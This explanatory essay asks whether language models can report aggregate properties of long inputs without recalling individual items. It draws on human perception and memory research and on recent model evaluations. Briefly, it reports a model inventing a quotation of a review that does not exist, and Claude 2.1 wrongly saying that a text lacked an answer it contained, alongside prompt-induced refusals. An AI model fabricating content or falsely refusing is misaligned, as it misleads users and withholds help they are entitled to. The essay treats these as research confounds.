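# Do language models report aggregate properties of their context when they cannot recall specific items?

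## What is being asked, and the human experiments behind it

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it a small piece at a time. People use these models to get through material they have no time to read, which requires both finding particular things in the material and describing it as a whole. A model can fail at one and still do the other. Suppose a hotel manager pastes 100 guest reviews into a model and asks how many are negative. The model's answer is about 70, and a hand count gives 71. The manager then asks for the wording of review 43. The model produces a fluent complaint about noise from the lift, but no such complaint appears anywhere in the file.

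It is not obvious where the 70 came from. The model may have tallied reviews it cannot quote, formed an overall impression and kept only that, extrapolated from a few reviews, or guessed that hotel reviews tend to be bad.

The *context* is the text (or images) a model receives as input for one answer, as opposed to what it learned in training. *Item-level recall* means reporting one element of the context, such as a word, a code or a single review. An *aggregate report* is a statement about the context as a whole. Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when one of these abilities fails and the other remains intact, and a *double dissociation* when the reverse pattern also occurs.

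Some aggregates require more accurate knowledge of the individual items than others. A proportion ("about 70% are negative") or an average ("3.1 stars") can be roughly right despite errors on individual items, since mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. An exact total ("71 are negative") is wrong if the reader misses even one negative review. The most frequent category is often easy to identify from a small sample. When 70 of 100 reviews are negative, someone who reads five of them at random will find a negative majority about five times in six. A model could often produce a plausible theme ("guests mostly complain about the staff") just from knowing that the text consists of hotel reviews.

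### How a language model handles its context

Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A 60-word review is roughly 80 tokens, so 100 of them are about 8,000. That is a small amount for current models, many of which accept hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, so lack of space does not explain the failure on review 43.

Most current models are *transformers*, which store a record of each token they read, so they do not have to remember the reviews the way a person does. This record, the *key-value cache*, holds two lists of numbers for each token at every layer of the network, a key and a value. The record of review 43 is therefore still there when the question comes. To produce a new token, units called *attention heads* compare another list of numbers, the query, with the keys, and mix the values in proportion to how well their keys match. If a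 head's query matches one token strongly, the head retrieves something close to that single item, but if it matches hundreds of tokens about equally, the head retrieves a blend. Some systems save space by replacing the full record with a smaller one, a *compressed memory*, and in those the wording of a review may be lost.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, and every layer adjusts that list. These numbers are the model's *internal activity* between input and answer. The last layer turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers can contain information that doesn't change which token the model outputs, so a wrong answer does not prove that the right answer was absent from them.

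Researchers study the inside of a language model mainly with probes and ablation. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the share of negative reviews, from the language model's internal activity. If it succeeds on new examples, the information can be decoded from that activity, though the language model may not use it. *Ablation* means disabling a component and checking which abilities suffer. If disabling certain attention heads ruined the model's ability to quote but left its estimate of 70 intact, the two abilities would depend at least partly on different components.

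It also matters whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If it does, it can mark each review as positive or negative and add up the marks. These notes become part of the context, so the total comes from written judgments of individual reviews. A model that answers immediately has to reach the figure within a fixed number of layers. People also count much better with a pencil, and the classic human experiments gave them no time to use one.

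### Letters that observers had but could not list

Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, studied the old puzzle of why people who see a card of letters for an instant insist that "they have seen more than they can remember afterwards". Sperling trained five observers over twelve sessions. Each card lit up for 50 milliseconds, and the observer tried to write down every symbol on it, guessing where unsure. Observers averaged 4.3 correct symbols, with individual averages from about 3.8 to 5.2. Adding symbols beyond that limit, changing their arrangement, or lengthening the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds made almost no difference to the number correct.

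Then he stopped asking for everything. Just as the card went dark a tone sounded, and its pitch indicated which row to write down. The observer could not know in advance which row it would be, so the score on that row works as a random sample of what the observer had available from the whole card, much as a few exam questions sample what a student knows. The estimate is a simple product:

letters available = average number correct in the requested row × number of rows

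For cards with three rows of four symbols, it was 9.1 out of 12, more than twice what the same people managed in whole report, when they tried to list everything. When Sperling delayed the tone by one second, accuracy on these cards dropped to 38%, or between four and five symbols out of 12, about the same as in whole report.

When asked for every letter, observers reported only about half of what they had available, and a narrower question revealed the rest. Likewise, one garbled quotation of review 43 does not show that a model has lost the review, since a different prompt, such as the review's opening words, might retrieve it. But the human trace vanished within about a second, whereas a full key-value cache does not fade while the model answers. Sperling also asked only for letters, so he did not test whether observers knew anything about the card as a whole.

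### Knowing the average without the members

Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, made that comparison with circular spots. Two undergraduates, who did not know the purpose of the study, saw a set of 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots for half a second, then a test display for another half second. Each set contained four sizes in equal numbers. Each size was 1.05 times the next smaller one in "similar" sets and 1.4 times in "dissimilar" sets.

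In the item task, which used the dissimilar sets, observers judged whether a single test spot had been in the set. They could not tell members from non-members of intermediate size, although the two differed by at least 18%, about three times the difference they could detect in a simpler comparison with spots of one size. This was true even for sets of four. When Ariely showed a member and a non-member side by side and asked which had been in the set, observers did only marginally better than chance. They knew the range, however, and tended to reject spots that were too large or too small for the set.

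In the average task, the observers judged whether the test spot was larger or smaller than the mean size of the set, and they did this well. Their threshold, roughly the size difference at which judgements become reliable, was 4 to 6% for similar spots and 6 to 12% for dissimilar ones. It did not rise as sets grew from 4 to 16 spots.

Imprecise perception of individual items can still produce an accurate average, because random errors partly cancel out. If each spot's perceived size carries an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the error of the average of *n* spots is σ/√*n*, so with 16 spots it is a quarter of σ. Alvarez (2011) points out that the benefit grows with the number of measurements and shrinks as their errors become correlated. Ariely simulated an ideal observer who perceives every spot with the same percentage of error. The error had to be 12% to match the human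 results on averages but 40% to match the results on membership, so averaging explains only part of the gap between the two. He speculated that the visual system builds a representation of the set and discards the members. Chong and Treisman (2003) gave the example of a tree, of which we keep only a global impression of variegated greens unless we attend to single leaves.

Two observers is a small sample, and there is a simpler explanation. In *Better than average*, Myczek and Simons (2008) challenged the claim that people process the whole display in parallel and compute its mean. Their computer model used accurate measurements of only a few items, and it performed as well as, or better than, a model that represented the whole set statistically.

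An observer could estimate the mean spot size in Ariely's displays from very few spots. In the similar sets, a spot picked at random is typically 5 to 6% from the mean, so one or two spots, seen accurately, would be nearly enough. In the dissimilar sets, a single random spot is typically almost 40% off, and the average of four random spots out of sixteen is still about 17% off, which is worse than the 6 to 12% that the observers achieved. But an observer could instead take the midpoint between the smallest and largest spots on a logarithmic scale, which is also the centre of the set because the four sizes were equally common and evenly spaced on that scale. This method requires only the range, which is the one thing about the spots that Ariely's observers demonstrably knew.

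Ariely (2008), in *Better than average?*, accepted the model as an intriguing existence proof but objected to treating it as an account of what people do. He wanted simulations that covered a wider range of findings and represented errors of judgement more accurately. Treisman (2008), in *Statistical processing*, also defended averaging across the display. That paper reviewed earlier dissociations between item tasks and averaging tasks, and added three experiments that showed circles for 200 to 500 milliseconds and compared the averaging account with sampling of one to four items. Later tests still have to address the sampling objection, because an accurate average is evidence of a summary over the whole set only if a few well-chosen items could not have produced it.

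### Colour diversity, and whether experience outruns report

Another weakness of using an average is that people can estimate it from very crude information about the items. Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2014), in *We See More Than We Can Report*, therefore asked people how varied a set of colours was, which requires telling the colours apart.

Their display was a grid of 24 coloured letters, in four rows of six, shown for 300 milliseconds. A white rectangle marked one row beforehand, and participants' main task was to remember its letters. After a 900-millisecond blank, a square marked one position in that row, and the participant named the letter that had been there. In some blocks the participant also judged whether colour diversity was high or low, either in the marked (cued) row or in the other three. High-diversity colours came from all 19 hues on a colour wheel, while low-diversity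 colours came from six neighbouring hues.

Participants judged colour diversity correctly 66% of the time on the uncued rows, where guessing gives 50%, and 69% of the time on the cued row, which was not reliably better. Judging the colours did not measurably reduce their memory for the letters. In Experiment 2 they held an estimated 3.08 letters in memory with the colour task and 2.94 without it. When Bronfman and colleagues told participants to prioritise the colours instead of the letters, correct diversity judgements rose from 65% to 75% and letter memory fell to 2.47. So attending to the colours can reduce letter memory, but participants do not seem to have made that trade-off in the ordinary condition. Better letter memory also did not go with worse colour judgements, across either participants or trials.

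The argument that people register individual colours rests on how noise affects different aggregates. *Impoverished or rich consciousness outside attentional focus* (Bronfman, Jacobson and Usher, 2019) reports a simulation in which a blur of 60 degrees on the colour wheel reduced accuracy at identifying a single colour to about 70%. The average of 18 equally blurred colours was still correct more than 95% of the time. But the simulated observer had to register each colour to within about 40 degrees to match human accuracy at judging colour diversity. Different aggregates can therefore imply different things about how well the individual items were registered.

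Experiments 1 to 4 did not, however, test whether participants could name the colours of individual letters outside the cued row. Bronfman and colleagues inferred that they could not from the known limit of three or four items, and said that the loss of the specific colours needed further confirmation. The experiments show that participants could report an aggregate without doing worse on the main task, but not that they were unable to report the individual colours, which a dissociation would also require.

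*Can you perceive ensembles without perceiving individuals?* (Ward, Bear and Scholl, 2016) tested whether people perceive the individual items. The researchers repeated the task but, on half the trials, shuffled the colours among the 18 letters in the uncued rows partway through, which left the colour diversity unchanged. In each of two experiments with 12 people, nobody noticed anything over 192 such trials. *Downgraded phenomenology* (Ward, 2018) puts the total at 3,456 missed changes. Participants still judged diversity successfully, and Ward and colleagues concluded that people can be aware of a summary without being aware of the individual elements.

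Ward grants that participants who missed a change might have seen every colour vividly but failed to retain the old arrangement for comparison. Bronfman and colleagues add that people may register which colours are present without linking each one to its location. They predict that viewers would notice if red and green replaced blue and yellow, even if colour diversity stayed the same. A language model might similarly recall a complaint correctly but attribute it to the wrong review, and a test that scored this as a complete failure to recall would be misleading.

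The few-items objection also applies here. Gross and Flombaum argue in *Does Perceptual Consciousness Overflow Cognitive Access?* that three colours from the uncued rows would be enough to produce the observed accuracy. By a simple count, two might be enough. Two hues from a low-diversity array are never more than five steps apart on the colour wheel, while two hues from a high-diversity array are more than five steps apart in 8 cases out of 19. A person who saw two colours perfectly and answered "high" only when they were more than five steps apart would be right 71% of the time, compared with 66% in the experiment.

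Bronfman and colleagues reply that such estimates assume noiseless perception and exact knowledge of where "low" ends, which participants had no feedback to learn. They could also cite Experiment 3, in which people still scored about 62% even though the six low-diversity hues were scattered around the wheel, so the distance between hues could no longer guide their judgements. Even there, someone who saw three letters accurately and checked whether any two shared a colour would get about 65% right, assuming that each letter took one of the available hues at random. The diversity results therefore establish that people register some colour information outside the cued row, but not that they register most of it.

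These experiments matter to philosophers because of a dispute about *overflow*, the thesis that conscious experience contains more than a person can use in reasoning and report. Ned Block, its best-known defender, distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (what an experience is like) from access consciousness (what is available for thought, speech and action). If people experience some contents without accessing them, the two cannot be the same thing. In *Rich conscious perception outside focal attention*, Block argues that the diversity judgement is a trace of conscious awareness of specific colours, slight enough to be reported without using up memory.

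Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher took the opposite view in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016). They argued that a few attended items, plus summary statistics for everything else, are enough to explain why the world looks rich. *An embarrassment of richnesses* objects that if our whole experience of a group of differently sized circles were a summary, each circle should look the average size.

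Phillips (2016), in *No watershed for overflow*, argues that neither Sperling's result nor the colour-diversity result settles the debate over overflow. Both sides can agree that the visual system registers many specific colours, computes a summary and then loses the colours, but they disagree about which stage is conscious. An opponent of overflow can hold that the specific colours stay unconscious and that the person experiences only something generic, such as "letter shapes in many colours".

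Bronfman and colleagues had tried to close this gap by flashing the letters for 16.7 milliseconds and following them with patterns that interfere with vision. Participants who rated the colours as invisible judged colour diversity at chance (47% correct), while those who saw them well were correct 84% of the time. Phillips replies that his account predicts the same result, because if the interference degrades the unconscious colour information, the summary built on it will be poor, and so will the experience of that summary.

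In their later paper, Bronfman and colleagues ask what it could be like to see a diversity of colours without seeing any particular colour. They argue that overflow remains the better explanation of the evidence as a whole. Block's case also relies on claims about how participants describe their own experience. In *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer traced those claims to a few informal remarks. They then reran Sperling's task and a related one using rectangles, and questioned the participants systematically. The answers varied, and most did not support overflow.

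The question about language models can be answered without settling this debate, because it concerns what a system represents and what it can report. The two camps are close on that narrower matter. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, found that people's explicit reports of summary statistics understate what they have represented about the set. Someone who reports an aggregate property poorly may therefore still have represented it well, just as someone who lists few letters may have had more available.

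### Verbatim and gist memory

*Fuzzy-trace theory*, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed from the 1980s onwards, is a closer match for text such as hotel reviews than the experiments with spots and colour wheels. They proposed that people form two kinds of memory trace for the same material, a *verbatim* trace that preserves the exact wording and a *gist* trace that preserves the meaning. Someone who reads "we waited fifty minutes and the soup was cold" may remember those words for a while and also remember that the restaurant was bad.

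The theory holds that people extract gist while they are reading, in parallel with the wording, rather than from what they still remember of the wording later. The two traces are separate, and the verbatim one becomes inaccessible sooner. An exact phrase from the text tends to bring back the wording, whereas people can answer a question about meaning from gist alone. Studies of children's reasoning partly motivated the theory. Brainerd and Reyna found that a child's success on a problem, such as deciding whether a farmer has more cows than horses, often had little to do with whether the child could remember the numbers.

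Unlike an average, a gist depends on interpretation. A reader of forty complaints about soup, queues and lost luggage may remember that "the place is badly run", though none of the guests wrote that. Relying on gist can also lead people to confidently remember something that fits the meaning but was never there, an error best known from experiments with themed word lists. The invented complaint about the lift fits this pattern. A system that had the gist of 100 mostly negative reviews but not their words would produce this sort of complaint, but so would a system that had read none of them and knew what unhappy hotel guests usually write.

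## How to tell a true summary from a guess or a small sample

Four explanations cover the main ways in which the hotel manager's model could have arrived at "about 70".

Under the *hidden-items explanation*, the model represents the individual reviews internally and computes its summary from them, even though it cannot report any single one. Under the *summary-route explanation*, it forms an overall impression as it reads and stores that impression separately from the reviews, so the impression can survive when the reviews are lost. Under the *few-items explanation*, it can still recall a few reviews and extrapolates from them. Under the *prior-guess explanation*, it doesn't use the reviews and bases its figure on general knowledge about hotels or a hint in the question, such as "why are so many guests unhappy?"

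These explanations predict different results when a tester changes the material before the model reads it, or asks about single reviews in a more helpful way.

| Explanation | Tester deletes all the reviews | Tester changes only reviews the model cannot report | Tester gives better cues for a lost review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden items | Summary changes | Summary follows the change | Review often comes back |
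| Summary route | Summary changes | Summary follows the change | Review stays lost |
| Few items | Summary changes | Summary stays the same | Review stays lost |
| Prior guess | Summary stays the same | Summary stays the same | No prediction |

A model might also combine these methods, for example by starting from a guess of 60% and adjusting it after a few reviews. Hidden items and a summary route are the hardest to tell apart from the outside, because an eleventh cue might retrieve a review that the first ten did not.

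### Building the test

A tester first needs reviews that nobody could guess. Each of the 100 reviews should be clearly positive or negative and contain an arbitrary detail, such as "the guest in room 412 lost a green umbrella", that cannot be inferred from the other 99. For each new context, a program then draws the share of negative reviews at random from 10% to 90%, so that knowing the usual share does not help, and shuffles the order. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) randomised the mix of labels in its long test inputs for the same reason.

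The tester asks for the share of negative reviews in each of many such contexts and plots the answers against the true shares. The slope is 0 if the model guesses from prior knowledge and close to 1 if its answers follow the reviews. The tester also asks the same question with the reviews deleted to find the model's guess. If the model answers 65% without any reviews, the same answer for a context with 70% negative reviews does not show that it used them.

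Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured slopes of this kind with coin tosses. They gave models a record of up to 64 tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next 100. After 64 tosses, the answers of Qwen3.8-27B followed the share of heads in the record with a slope of 0.97, the same as an ideal observer who starts with no opinion about the coin. Three smaller models had slopes of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32. When asked instead for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the same three models had slopes of 0.43 to 0.66. A tester who used only the first question would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B, with its slope of 0.02, ignored the record, so aggregate questions need to be asked in several wordings.

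Item questions ("what did the guest in room 412 lose?") and aggregate questions ("what share of the reviews are angry?") should concern the same context, since one set of reviews may be easier than another. The two kinds of question should also go to the model in separate runs, because each answer becomes part of the context. If the model has just quoted six angry reviews, those quotes could affect its estimate of the share that are angry.

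The tester should run each test both with and without written reasoning, because a total calculated from written notes is neither recall nor a direct impression of the whole. In the coin experiment, Qwen3-8B's slope rose from 0.20 to 0.96 when it counted the heads in writing. When larger models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the counts and used the total as their answer, even when they had miscounted. This comparison is impossible with some commercial models. For example, Li and colleagues could not switch off Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning step, and they could not tell from replies alone whether a result arose in the answer or in the computation before it.

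### How accurate a small sample can be

A slope of 1 rules out a pure guess but not a small sample. Someone who reads nine random reviews and reports the share of negative ones among them is right on average, so their slope is also 1. How widely the answers scatter distinguishes a small sample from a true summary.

Suppose a model can reach *k* of *N* reviews, that chance alone decides which ones, and that a share *p* of all *N* is negative. If the model reports the share among its *k* reviews, the standard error, which measures how far its answers typically fall from the truth, is

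standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*) × √((*N* − *k*)/(*N* − 1))

The first factor is the sampling error of an opinion poll. The second reduces the error because the model never draws the same review twice, and the error falls to zero when *k* equals *N*. With 100 reviews of which 70% are negative, the error is about 15 percentage points for 9 reviews, 8 points for 25 and 5 points for 50.

A summary is evidence that a model used more than a few items only if it is more accurate than a random sample of as many items as the model can report. A model that can report 25 reviews and typically misses the true share by 8 points has done no better than a random sample of 25. A model that can report 9 and typically misses by 5 points is unlikely to be relying on those 9 alone, because a random sample would need about 46 reviews to be that accurate.

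One good answer is almost no evidence. When 70 of 100 reviews are negative, someone who reads nine at random has a 28% chance of finding exactly six negative and so answering 67%. The manager's "about 70" could easily be this kind of luck. With 50 contexts, a tester can estimate the model's typical error to within roughly a tenth of its value, which is enough to tell 15 points from 8. The true shares must also vary widely across those contexts, because if they were always near 70%, a model could beat the bound by guessing 70% every time.

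The bound is only as good as the tester's figure for *k*, and quotation is the wrong way to obtain it. A model may have lost the words of review 43 and still know that it was negative, and this is all that the estimate requires. So the tester has to ask of each review, in a separate run, whether it was positive or negative. Guessing inflates the score. When an item question offers *m* options, a standard correction is

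share known = (share correct − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

If a model gets 62% of two-option questions right, it recalls about 24% of the reviews, assuming it guesses on the rest. The relevant bound for 100 reviews is about 8 points.

This correction assumes that the model either knows a review or guesses blindly. But the model might have a faint impression of every review and judge each one correctly 62% of the time. The pattern of errors can distinguish these cases. Suppose a model registers all 100 reviews but misjudges a fifth of the negative ones and a fifth of the positive ones. If 70 are negative, it misses 14 of them and wrongly counts 6 positive ones, so it reports 62% negative. Across many contexts, its answers plotted against the true percentage are pulled towards 50%, with a slope of 0.6, and scatter by only about 4 points around that line. A model that reads nine reviews perfectly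 has a slope of 1 and a scatter of up to 15 points or so. These differences shrink if a model corrects for its own errors or adjusts a small sample towards a prior guess, so the tester should look at slope and scatter together.

Research on human vision, where the sampling objection arose, has used the accuracy of people's reports to estimate how many items they drew on. Khvostov, Ásgeirsson and Kristjánsson (2025), in *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions*, showed ten people 36 coloured disks for 800 milliseconds and asked how many had a particular colour. They fitted each person's answers with a model that samples some of the disks, with noise. The best fits required between 19 and 36 disks, far more than the three or four that people can hold in working memory. However, the model multiplies each count by a random whole number between 1 and an upper limit,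 which is 36 divided by the sample size. For samples of 19 or more that number is always 1, but for smaller samples it can vary, which adds error that a sensible observer would avoid. This may partly explain why the best fits needed so many disks. A study that applies the method to language models should assume that small samples are used as well as possible.

### When the reachable items come from the edges

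The formula also assumes that the reachable reviews are a random selection, but in language models they often are not. Many models make better use of material at the start or end of a long text than in the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) surveys this research and notes that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the pattern changes with the task and the length of the text.

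*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that models' summaries of several news articles stay closest in meaning to the article that came first. The size of this position bias is hard to predict. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small Google model, Gemma 4-e4b, pairs of notes recommending different words and measured which word it favoured. The first note had an advantage in all ten versions of the test. Compared with a neutral position, coming first multiplied a word's odds by about 1.2 in one version and 2.4 in another, although the disagreement between the notes was the same. The experiment used only 13 word pairs, but it is a reason not to assume that position bias measured on one task will be the same on a differently worded one.

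Suppose the manager pastes in 100 reviews in date order. Half of the first ten and half of the last ten are negative, as are 60 of the 80 in between, so 70 of the 100 are negative. A model that draws on only the first ten and last ten will answer 50%, even if it recalls them perfectly. That is 20 points off, while the formula gives an error of about 9 points for 20 random reviews. In another file, the reviews at the edges might resemble the whole, and the same model would look excellent. Shuffling the reviews separately for each context turns this bias into random error, so the formula applies again.

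A tester can also reorder the same 100 reviews, with the negative ones at the start and end in one version and in the middle in another, and compare the answers. *Understanding Mood of the Crowd with Facial Expressions* describes a similar experiment in which people judged which expression was more frequent in a crowd of faces. Their judgements changed with the arrangement, even though the expected result for the whole crowd was the same. The researchers inferred that people relied on a small group of faces.

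In a language model the inference is less direct, because attention can take in every review and still weight them unequally. If ten of 100 reviews carry half the total weight and the other ninety share the rest equally, the estimate is about as accurate as a random sample of 36, even though all 100 contribute. Changing only the reviews that the model cannot report is more informative. If the tester changes twenty of those from positive to negative and the model's estimate of the percentage of negative reviews rises by close to 20 points, the model cannot have relied only on the reviews it can report.

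### What "cannot recall" may mean

All of this depends on knowing which items the model cannot access, and a failed answer is weak evidence of that. A model may name the wrong item, decline to answer, fail to name an item it could pick from a list, or fail only because of how the question was worded.

In a well-known 2023 test, refusals were mistaken for failures of recall. An outside tester hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long file of startup essays, then asked Claude 2.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco. The model often replied that the essays did not contain the answer. According to Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, the model tended not to base an answer on a sentence that looked out of place. When the company started the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:",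 the score rose from 27% to 98%.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) studied the opposite manipulation, an instruction that makes refusals more likely. They planted invented facts in Balzac's novel cycle *La Comédie Humaine*, condensed to fit the limits of four models, and wrote 30-question quizzes to test whether a model could reproduce a planted fact, draw an inference from the facts, and avoid inventing information. In the main experiment, they placed one paragraph of facts at ten depths in texts of ten lengths, and the models took each of the 100 resulting quizzes with two prompts. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer where the text was not explicit. The stricter one also told the model to answer "Not mentioned" if the text gave no basis for an answer, and ended "Don't make it up." ChatGPT-5-mini, one of the four models tested, graded all the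 answers, and a human checker agreed with 59 of a sample of 60 grades.

At each model's maximum length, the results were:

| Model | Maximum length (tokens) | Planted facts reproduced, standard prompt | Planted facts reproduced, "Don't make it up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 99% | 97% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 89% | 72% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 68% | 67% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99% | 97% |

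ChatGPT-5-mini's score for inferences also fell, from 88% to 68%, while its score for not inventing things rose from 73% to 90%. That gain is partly real, but Ebrahimzadeh and Salili point out that a model that refused every question would score 100% on this measure. The text was identical under both prompts, so the change in prompt alone accounts for the 17 points of apparent forgetting. Claude-4.5-haiku's failures are of a different kind, since the stricter prompt hardly changed them.

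Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through full-length texts in nine patterns. With the standard prompt, ChatGPT-5-mini reproduced all ten when they were spread evenly and none in one pattern that bunched them around the middle. The researchers attribute such failures to dispersed evidence, but the evenly spread facts were just as dispersed and the model reproduced them all. Position seems at least as likely a cause. Each score is based on ten facts in one text, so a single unlucky run could produce an extreme score.

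They asked no aggregate questions, but the stricter prompt could create a false dissociation. A cautious model may still offer "about 70%", which is openly an estimate, but refuse to give a quotation it would have got right, because quotations have to be exact. Testers should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers and give the model the same permission to guess on item questions as on aggregate questions.

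Psychologists distinguish recall (producing an item) from recognition (identifying it when shown). The gap between them can be large in language models. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and asked for the word. When a model failed all 21 attempts to produce an English word, it could usually still pick the word out of four options, with clear successes outnumbering clear failures by about 11 to 1. When given the first letter, the models produced the missing English word 62% of the time, compared with 11% when they tried again without it. The models had learned these words in training rather than read them in a context, but a review's opening words could serve as the same kind of cue.

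Recognition tests can also overstate what a model remembers. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, the models chose the replacement in 28 to 41% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Some correct choices may also come from working out which option fits. If a hotel's guests mostly complain about noise, an invented complaint about a rude receptionist would be a poor wrong option because a model could rule it out from the gist alone. Recombining real reviews produces better wrong options. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of facts such as which person was in which place, then asked about true pairs and reshuffled ones. As each person or place appeared in more facts, the models accepted more of the false pairs. They still accepted nearly all the true ones, so a test with only true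 pairs would have shown almost perfect memory.

The format of the question also affects the comparison. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots got 87% of news questions right in multiple choice and 70 to 71% when they had to write the answer. If a tester asks for reviews in free text and for the majority opinion in multiple choice, a gap of that size could appear even if the model remembered both equally well. Multiple choice can also lower scores. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of models on long recordings, five models all answered one summary question correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong option when they saw a list.

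Even a complete failure to recall can depend on wording. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model retrieved facts it had learned in training 0% of the time when the request took the form of a list and 95% when it ended in "is". A tester should therefore call a review lost only after several wordings, a cue and a fair recognition test have all failed. This makes the few-items explanation harder to rule out, because each review recovered this way raises *k* and tightens the bound.

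### Why one-way failures prove little

Suppose a model passes all these checks but quotes only 10% of the reviews, while its estimate of the negative share is within ten points of the truth 90% of the time. Quoting may be harder than estimating. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) repeats the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would conclude that the brain has separate systems for the two.

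Scoring can create the same illusion. A model whose estimates of a count typically miss by 3 is right about 13% of the time if only the exact number earns a point, and almost always if any answer within 10 earns one. The choice of scoring rule can therefore make the model look worse or better at aggregates than at items. Li and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-27B, whose coin estimates followed the record closely, gave the exact number of heads in only 7% of cases. Partial credit complicates the comparison further. Bertsch and colleagues score a numerical answer as 0.75 raised to the power of its error, so an answer of 67 earns 0.42 when the truth is 70, while a wrong label, date or name earns nothing.

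A double dissociation is stronger evidence because unequal difficulty alone does not readily explain it. The classic case comes from two patients with brain injuries. HM could repeat a short string of digits normally but could not form new long-term memories, while KF could hardly repeat two digits but learned new material normally. If long-term learning were just the harder task, KF should have failed at it too.

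However, Shallice showed that a single system can produce what looks like a double dissociation. For example, a model with a lightly compressed memory might quote 50% of the reviews correctly and get 90% of the shares right, while under heavy compression it quotes 30% correctly and gets 10% of the shares right. The model does better on shares than on quotations in the first condition and worse in the second, but the amount of surviving memory alone can explain both results if accuracy falls gradually for quotations but stays high at first and then drops sharply for shares. The heavily compressed version is worse at both tasks. A crossover, in which one version is better at quoting and the other is better at estimating shares, is more convincing because a memory loss that can only hurt performance cannot produce it. A stricter or more lenient scoring rule can hide a crossover but should not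 reverse it, because a crossover compares two versions on the same task.

Even a crossover has other possible causes. A single setting, such as an instruction to read for the main points, might help one task and hurt the other. Kadlec and van Rooij therefore point to a stricter pattern called *reversed association*, in which the two scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. No single quantity can produce this pattern if each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases.

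Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, recommend a related check, the *state-trace plot*. It shows each condition, such as a length of text or a degree of compression, as one point, with the item score on one axis and the aggregate score on the other. If all the points lie on a single rising curve, one underlying quantity can explain them, even if the two scores are far apart. Stephens and colleagues applied the method to experiments that psychologists had cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning and two systems of category learning, and much of that evidence disappeared. If some points clearly fall off the curve, at least two quantities vary. Both could belong to the same mechanism, such as how sharply an attention head focuses and how much of the text it can attend to.

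## How attention produces single items, averages and counts

An attention head can return one review or a blend of them all, and the same short calculation does both. The head gives every earlier token *j* a score for how well its key matches the current query. The *softmax* function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

score *s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ)/√*d*

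weight *a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *q* is the query, *k*ⱼ and *v*ⱼ are the key and value of token *j*, *d* is the number of entries in a key, and exp(*s*) is 2.718… raised to the power *s*. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight, relative to the others, by about 2.7. A lead of ten points multiplies it by about 22,000, so the output is close to a copy of that token's value. If all the scores are equal, the output is a plain average of the tokens' values.

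*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) calls a function *sharp* if its result depends on a fixed number of inputs, however many it receives. Finding the largest number in a list is sharp, but averaging the list is not. By this definition, quoting review 43 is a sharp task, unlike estimating the share of negative reviews.

### Why single items get harder to pick out

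Suppose the token that a head is looking for outscores each of the *N* − 1 other tokens by the same gap *g*. Its weight is

e^*g*/(e^*g* + *N* − 1)

| Tokens in the context | Weight on the target when *g* = 10 | Gap needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

At 100,000 tokens, 82% of the attention weight goes to tokens other than those the head is meant to retrieve. A head that averages does not need to maintain a score gap, so extra tokens do not degrade its output in this way.

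The equal gap is a simplification. In real text a few tokens resemble the target closely and most hardly at all, and a model has many heads in many layers. A model could also learn larger gaps, but Veličković and colleagues proved that if a head's scores never differ by more than δ, no token among *n* can have a weight above exp(δ)/*n*. A standard transformer with a finite vocabulary always has such a δ, so a head that attends to the whole text cannot keep its weight concentrated on a few tokens once the text is long enough.

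How soon that happens depends on the spread. When Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to Gemma 2B, a small Google model, the spread averaged 5.7 across its heads. A head with that spread can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens, so the typical head had to blend many tokens. The largest spread was 14.8, enough for a head to put over 70% of its weight on one token out of a million.

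They also trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. This shows that sharp attention learned on short inputs does not carry over to much longer ones. A model trained on long inputs might do better.

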